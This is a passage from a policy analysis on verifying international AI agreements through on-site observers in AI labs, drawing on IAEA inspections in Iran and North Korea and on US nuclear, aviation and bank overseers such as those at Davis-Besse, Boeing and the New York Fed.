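| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement on wider inspections, and other extra monitoring | Visits to undeclared places, and access to the workshops that make centrifuges |
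| June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras | A record of work on centrifuges |
| September 2023 | Withdrew its approval of several inspectors | About a third of the most experienced group |
| July 2025 | Passed a law suspending cooperation | Routine access to declared sites |
| November 2025 | Cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections | An agreed way back into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed |

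Visas give a host another way to slow inspectors down. The Additional Protocol requires a government to issue them within a month and make them valid for at least a year, but Iran no longer applies the protocol. A late visa can look like ordinary bureaucratic delay, so other governments find it hard to treat as a breach.

Iran's exclusion of inspectors in 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell political retaliation from concealment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, complained in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the excluded inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment technology, but acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency formally allowed it to exclude them. A diplomat in Vienna quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said the group included every French and German inspector. No American or British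 inspectors remained by then. Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion retaliation for "political abuses" by those four countries, according to Agence France-Presse's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

Iran could have removed these inspectors to punish France and Germany or to hide something at an enrichment plant. The IAEA's board took no action when it met that November, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. By contrast, when Iraq expelled only the American inspectors in 1997, UNSCOM withdrew nearly everyone and got all its inspectors back into the country.

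#### Two wars

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Having inspectors in the country did not protect the sites. The IAEA withdrew them all by the end of the month for their safety. Iranian lawmakers had voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president approved the decision a week later, according to UN News (2025).

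Inspectors then regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's board, records ten inspections in October and November 2025 at facilities undamaged by the bombing. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran did nothing to carry it out and cancelled it on 20 November, when the board passed a resolution demanding more information. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once and none of the damaged ones.

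Iran argued that normal inspections were impossible while it faced threats of attack. On 3 February Grossi replied that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, and inspections stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records one exception that spring, a visit in early June to the Bushehr power station, whose reactor runs on Russian fuel.

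That month the United States and Iran signed a peace memorandum, and Grossi announced that inspections would follow. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reported that a senior Iranian diplomat had ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have vetoes.

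By mid-November the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi has estimated that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The agency also did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images had shown vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium and activity at some of the bombed plants, but the agency could not tell from the images what the activity was for.

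*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. They may be right, since Iran could be protecting its uranium to build a bomb later. But it also has an obvious reason to keep its remaining sites secret from countries that have bombed it twice. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. Iran's concern about confidentiality was reasonable after UNSCOM.

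In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) gave the board the Western governments' reply that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. This addresses the concern about inspectors' safety inside a damaged plant, but not Iran's concern about what would happen to the plant after they left.

### How much an expulsion proves

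A rival has to judge how likely the host was to expel its observers if it was not cheating. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the leading state attempts a breakout, and that in all other years it has only ordinary quarrels with its rival. It expels the observers in 80% of breakouts and 10% of quarrels. Out of 1,000 such years:

| | Breakout | Ordinary quarrel | Chance that an expulsion means a breakout |
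|---|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 50 | 950 | |
| Expulsions, if 10% of quarrels lead to one | 40 | 95 | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |
| Expulsions, if 2% of quarrels lead to one | 40 | 19 | 40 ÷ 59 = 68% |

In the first case, an expulsion raises the chance of a breakout from 5% to about 30%. The rival should be alarmed, but if it assumed a breakout, it would be wrong about 70% of the time. If hosts seldom expelled observers in quarrels, an expulsion would raise the chance to about 68%. Observers who stay are also useful, because a year without an expulsion lowers the chance to about 1% in either case.

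An expulsion is a much weaker warning after a war. If a host whose rivals had just bombed it would expel inspectors half the time even with no plan to build a weapon, an expulsion would raise the chance of a breakout only from 5% to 8%. The bombing might also make the host want a weapon more, so its rivals should probably start from a figure higher than 5%. But most of their fear would then come from the war rather than the expulsion.

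The example also assumes that a cheating host must expel its observers. North Korea did not have to expel anyone from Yongbyon to work on enrichment elsewhere. If a leading state could do its forbidden training at a secret site, it might expel observers in only 40% of breakouts, and an expulsion would then mean a 17% chance of a breakout. The observers' continued presence would also be weaker evidence that no breakout was under way.

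#### Adding up small steps

A host that understands this arithmetic may prefer to reduce access a little at a time. Suppose each small step, such as removing a camera or refusing a visa, is twice as likely in a breakout as in a quarrel. One step raises the chance of a breakout from 5% to about 10%, two raise it to 17%, and three raise it to 30%, as much as an expulsion did in the first example. A rival that waits for an expulsion could ignore a series of small steps that is equally strong evidence.

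The calculation could also count the same evidence several times, because it treats the steps as independent. A host in one long dispute may remove cameras, refuse visas and reject inspectors all for the same reason. Iran's steps from 2021 to 2023 look at least partly like this. An observer in an AI lab could log every request for access, along with the host's answer and stated reason. The rival could then see whether refusals were spread across the lab or concentrated on one team.

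Small losses of access can also be hard to reverse. The IAEA has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has. In 2000 it estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years, even with full cooperation. If observers were absent from an AI lab for three months, they might never find out what the lab had trained during that time, because it could have deleted the records.

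### Enough time to act

Even a reliable warning helps only if other governments have time to use it:

time from alarm to breakout > time to agree on a response + time for the response to work

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test three years and nine months after expelling inspectors. That was long enough for almost any response, but the governments concerned never agreed on a strong one. After finding Iran in breach, the IAEA's board waited 15 months before referring the matter to the Security Council. The board hoped that patience would persuade Iran to cooperate, which was reasonable while most of the known enrichment plants were closed or destroyed by bombing. Patience would be much riskier with an AI lab that was still running.

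METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before gives a rough idea of the difference. If a leading lab is six months ahead and keeps that pace while its rival stays at the old one, its lead grows every month by a month of progress at the old pace. In the 103 days between North Korea's expulsion order and the Security Council's discussion, the lead would grow from six months to more than nine. In the time North Korea took to test a bomb, it would grow to more than four years. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the lead would more than double in the 103 days.

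The rival would probably speed up too, so the gap would grow more slowly. But the calculation also assumes that the leader's pace stays constant, and better AI may keep increasing it. Governments could try to work out a deadline by counting kilograms of plutonium, but the rival could not work out its own because nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive.

If a state expels observers who report directly to their own government, that government can respond without waiting for a board or the Security Council, an advantage over observers from an international body. The government could still lose weeks if its ministries only began to discuss a response after the expulsion.

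### Making removal rarer in quarrels

Heavy penalties for expulsion would prevent some false alarms, but they would also deter cheats from expelling observers. Suppose penalties halved both figures in the example, so that hosts expelled observers in 40% of breakouts and 5% of quarrels. An expulsion would still be eight times as likely in a breakout as in a quarrel, so the chance that it meant a breakout would still be 30%. The most helpful rules are those that an honest host can accept even when angry but a cheat cannot.

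One such rule would let a host replace its observers but not leave the posts empty. If the United States fell out with China, it could send the Chinese observers home, provided it admitted an agreed team from third countries within 48 hours. A host that only wanted to punish China would have little reason to refuse the substitutes, while one hiding a forbidden training run could not safely accept any. The substitutes would need to pass security checks beforehand, and some would need enough technical skill to take over immediately.

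Limits on rejecting individuals would deal with cases like Iran's in 2023. An AI agreement could let the host remove individual observers, as the missile treaty did, but cap removals, for example at two a year for a team of twenty, unless an arbitrator approved more. It could also forbid the host from rejecting everyone of one nationality or everyone with a particular skill.

Hosts also need a permitted way to protest. Iran retaliated against Western governments through the inspectors partly because the inspectors were within its reach. An agreement could let an offended host send a quarter of the observers home for 30 days, as long as the cameras, seals and automatic records of chip use stayed in place. If the host disabled those too, the rival would have much more reason to worry. North Korea began to disable the cameras six days before it ordered the inspectors out.

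The observers' own government would have to accept limits too. It could not use them to plant listening devices or choose targets, because a host that discovered this would have good reason to expel them. It also could not attack the sites they watched. If observers had to leave for their own safety, the agreement could require the host to preserve the records and readmit the observers within a fixed number of days after the danger passed. The IAEA had no such agreed timetable in June 2025 and spent the following months negotiating over access that Iran was already obliged to give.

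## Resident nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and aircraft designees

Observers can keep their access for years and still miss what they are there to find. American regulators have long relied on overseers who work inside regulated companies and whom the companies cannot simply send home. Some failed to recognise a serious danger, and others recognised it and kept quiet. The usual explanation is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. Capture has several causes, which would not all affect a foreign observer in the same way.

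### Residents at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021) counted about 148 resident inspectors at 67 facilities in October 2013, with at least two at each reactor site. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming, which is far more than OpenAI's outside assessors have.

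The NRC's manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards a plant's owner. Supervisors should talk to their residents several times a week, watch them at work once a year, and check whether they verify what the owner tells them. Each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. Supervisors also ask plant managers for their opinion of the inspectors, which may reveal bullying but could also make inspectors reluctant to annoy anyone.

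The NRC bars certain employees from owning shares in nuclear companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that eleven of these employees admitted within a year that they owned such shares. In the cases it had completed, it found no evidence that they had worked substantially on matters involving those companies. Until 2025, the NRC limited a resident inspector's tour at a plant to seven years.

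#### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through cracks and eaten away 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still contained the hot, pressurised water. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

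GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 audit, reports that the residents had seen several signs of the corrosion. The air coolers around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff then cleaned acid off them 28 times in under three years. Rust kept turning up in the filters of the radiation monitors. Leakage of cooling water settled at two and a half to four times its old rate, though still well below the legal limit. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The resident did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them important and would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting. Company records wrongly indicated that it had cleaned the lid.

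The residents did not know what acid and rust together could mean, they trusted a company that the NRC rated as a good performer, and they had several hundred of the company's own problem reports to deal with each month. Friendship does not seem to have been the problem. The NRC's inspector general, Bell (2004), wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that one resident reported the conditions to his regional manager, but that the information never reached the other managers who could have evaluated it.

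Bell's office had already investigated a separate failure at headquarters, in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). After cracks appeared at other reactors, the NRC asked the owners of those most at risk to inspect them by the end of 2001, which meant shutting them down. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the spring refuelling. Inspectors had found cracks at all six reactors of similar design, so NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December, and the agency's lawyers raised no objection.

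On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February and run it slightly cooler until then. NRC staff discussed the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people still wanted to issue the order. The second vote was only about whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC dropped the order and documented its reasons a year later.

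Bell concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. Its staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem, although the NRC may act whenever it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. Some staff had worried about defending the order in court. But FirstEnergy's president said he had told the NRC that the plant would close voluntarily if the agency's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough.

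The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of Bell's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In the staff's defence, they were judging the risk from cracks, which turned out to be smaller than they had assumed, and nobody knew about the hole. But by 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating reactor to shut down in its 28-year history. It did so after finding control room staff asleep in 1987, and the evidence against a training run will seldom be that clear.

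#### Longer stays and fewer inspections

The NRC has since trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. Since 2005 it has also stressed a rule that inspectors should not track trends in minor issues. The rule keeps them focused on the biggest risks, but each sign at Davis-Besse looked minor until someone considered them together. Observers in an AI lab should therefore record small oddities as well as refused requests for access.

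In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit on a resident inspector's tour from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Residents have to live near their plants, and Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, blamed part of the difficulty on making them move every seven years. Since 2024, managers have also been able to give an inspector another tour at the same plant without a job elsewhere in between.

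In March 2026 the NRC approved a lighter inspection programme. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an NRC fact sheet, puts the total cut in routine inspection hours at 38%, including earlier and proposed changes, and justifies it partly by the industry's improved performance. The NRC kept two residents at each plant but dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Dropping procedures that had found few problems is a sensible way to save time, though Davis-Besse also had a good record until workers found the hole in its reactor vessel head.

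### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers, called designees, check and approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturers pay their salaries. The FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to do all of this work itself. Boeing's unit of designees and support staff had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45, when two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

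In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report describes designees who knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA. Some raised concerns only inside Boeing, which did not make adequate changes. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of designees perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

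The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will prove that a design is safe. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, and key FAA engineers did not understand how powerful it was. Boeing's designees had better access than any resident inspector, but Boeing controlled their careers.

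A December 2020 reform law requires the FAA to approve designees individually and give them advisers from its own staff. It also forbids company managers from interfering with designees and protects their right to contact the FAA directly. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish designees through their pay or layoff rankings.

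The FAA took back from Boeing the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more of its own inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing approve some of these aircraft again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks, and in October it raised the limit to 42. Taking turns lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own. A government could likewise have an AI company's internal auditors take turns with outside ones and compare their findings.

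### Examiners inside the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review how it dealt with risks to the whole financial system. Beim (2014) told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had invited him. The New York Fed supervises many of the largest American banks, and some of its examiners worked in the banks' own offices. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his review, and he refused.

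Beim traced much of the trouble to the New York Fed itself. Managers weakened findings by putting them through layers of review until everyone could agree, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, as Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) recounts. Examiners were demoralised when a bank complained about them and their managers gave them too little support, according to Credit Union Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). They also needed good relations with bankers to do their work, and many thought it best to avoid confrontation.

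The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs as an examiner in late 2011 and dismissed her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. Several conversations concerned a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander appear better capitalised, which Segarra's boss called "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, one Fed employee suggested reassuring the bank that the Fed's questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep volunteering information. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change this finding.

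The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. Segarra chose what to record, and the recordings cover only a few months at one bank. But they fit what Beim found two years earlier in a review the New York Fed had commissioned.

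### Measuring the effect of closeness

Investigations of scandals look at cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often closeness distorts an inspection. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the factory was paying for the audit. The first result may partly reflect real improvements at factories since the last visit.

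State and federal supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, so their judgements of the same bank can be compared. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. State officials are closer to local banks and may care more about the local economy, but the two groups also differ in training and resources.

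The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors independently of the plants.

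### Which pressures would affect a foreign observer?

The domestic cases involve four pressures: dependence on the host for information, friendship with its staff, the hope of a future job, and the fear of causing a costly halt. Their strength in an AI lab would depend on where the observer comes from. The following ratings are rough judgements.

| Pressure | Observer from the rival state | Inspector from a third country |
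|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the host for information | Strong | Strong |
| Friendship with staff | Weak at first | Moderate |
| Hope of a job with the host | Weak | Strong |
| Fear of causing a costly halt | Weak, and possibly reversed | Strong |

Any observer would need the lab's staff to explain its code and records. A foreign observer would probably depend more on official explanations than an NRC resident does, because employees would be wary of casual conversation. The observer might then be lenient with the lab to keep information coming, as some of Segarra's colleagues wanted to be with Goldman. Friendship would develop more slowly between rivals, although the marriages at Votkinsk show that close relationships can still form. Some friendship is also useful, since people tell their friends things they would never put in a report.

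The evidence on whether later jobs in industry compromise overseers is mixed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private employers when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise rather than rewarding leniency. But former overseers can also give their new employers access to confidential information. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $50 million after an employee who had come from the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there.

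A Chinese government observer would be unlikely to get a job at an American lab afterwards, but the host's intelligence service might offer the observer money or a new life in the United States in return for favourable reports. For inspectors from third countries, the temptation would more likely be a job at a frontier lab, which could pay them far more than an international body could.

The cost of a halt might even encourage foreign observers to call for one. When the NRC considered closing Davis-Besse, the cost would have fallen on an American company, and one of the agency's goals was to avoid unnecessary burdens on such companies. Stopping an American training run would do China little harm and might help it catch up, so a Chinese observer would be tempted to raise the alarm too often. The temptation would be weaker if an alarm committed China to sanctions that hurt its own exporters.

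National loyalty can protect an observer from capture by the host, but it also makes it easier for the observer's own intelligence service to direct them, as American agencies used UN inspectors in Iraq. An NRC resident inspector is more likely to fall short of the NRC's definition of objectivity by favoring the plant, while a rival state's observer is more likely to do so by being hostile to the laboratory.

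### Remedies

Rotation limits friendship, but new observers take time to learn what is normal, and the problem with the residents at Davis-Besse was a lack of knowledge. In an AI lab, rotation would also expose secrets to more people. If a team of six changed every two years, 30 people would work in the lab over a decade, and each might remember its training methods. With ten-year tours, only six would. A tour of three or four years, with moves between research teams, might be a reasonable compromise. Spending a week at another site, as the NRC's residents do, would help too, because an observer who has seen a second lab can better tell when the first is unusual, but the second lab would have to accept the risk of a leak to its competitor.

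Pairing an observer from the rival state with one from a third country would make both false alarms and missed warnings less likely. The two should write separate reports, because the New York Fed's search for consensus weakened its findings. Any disagreement between the reports would also be informative. Pairing would do less to prevent spying, because neither observer would know what the other said after going home.

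A rival's observers could easily be paid separately from the lab, since their own government would employ them. Inspectors from third countries would need fixed salaries from an international fund, and perhaps compensation if they were barred from working for AI companies for some years afterwards. The fund should also pay for their AI tools, whereas METR currently gets such tools free from the companies it assesses. A second team could recheck a random sample of the inspectors' findings, as in Gujarat, if the lab kept its records unaltered.

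Observers also need the right to report directly to someone who can understand their findings. At Davis-Besse, a resident's warning stopped with one manager, and the technical specialists who might have recognised the danger never saw it. A host would worry that direct reports were going to spies. The agreement could require observers to send their reports to a named technical agency in the rival state and give the host a copy at the same time, as the missile treaty did with its monthly reports. The host could then answer an accusation but not delay or edit it. The observer could still pass on other secrets in private.

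NRC headquarters already had enough evidence for a shutdown order and chose not to issue it, so better reporting would not have helped. An AI agreement could put the burden of proof on the lab by requiring it to show within a few days that a disputed training run was permitted, or else pause the run. The NRC had a similar standard in 2001, but its staff asked for proof of danger anyway. An automatic pause at the deadline would be harder to avoid, but a rival could abuse it by disputing one run after another, so the agreement would also need to limit the number of challenges.
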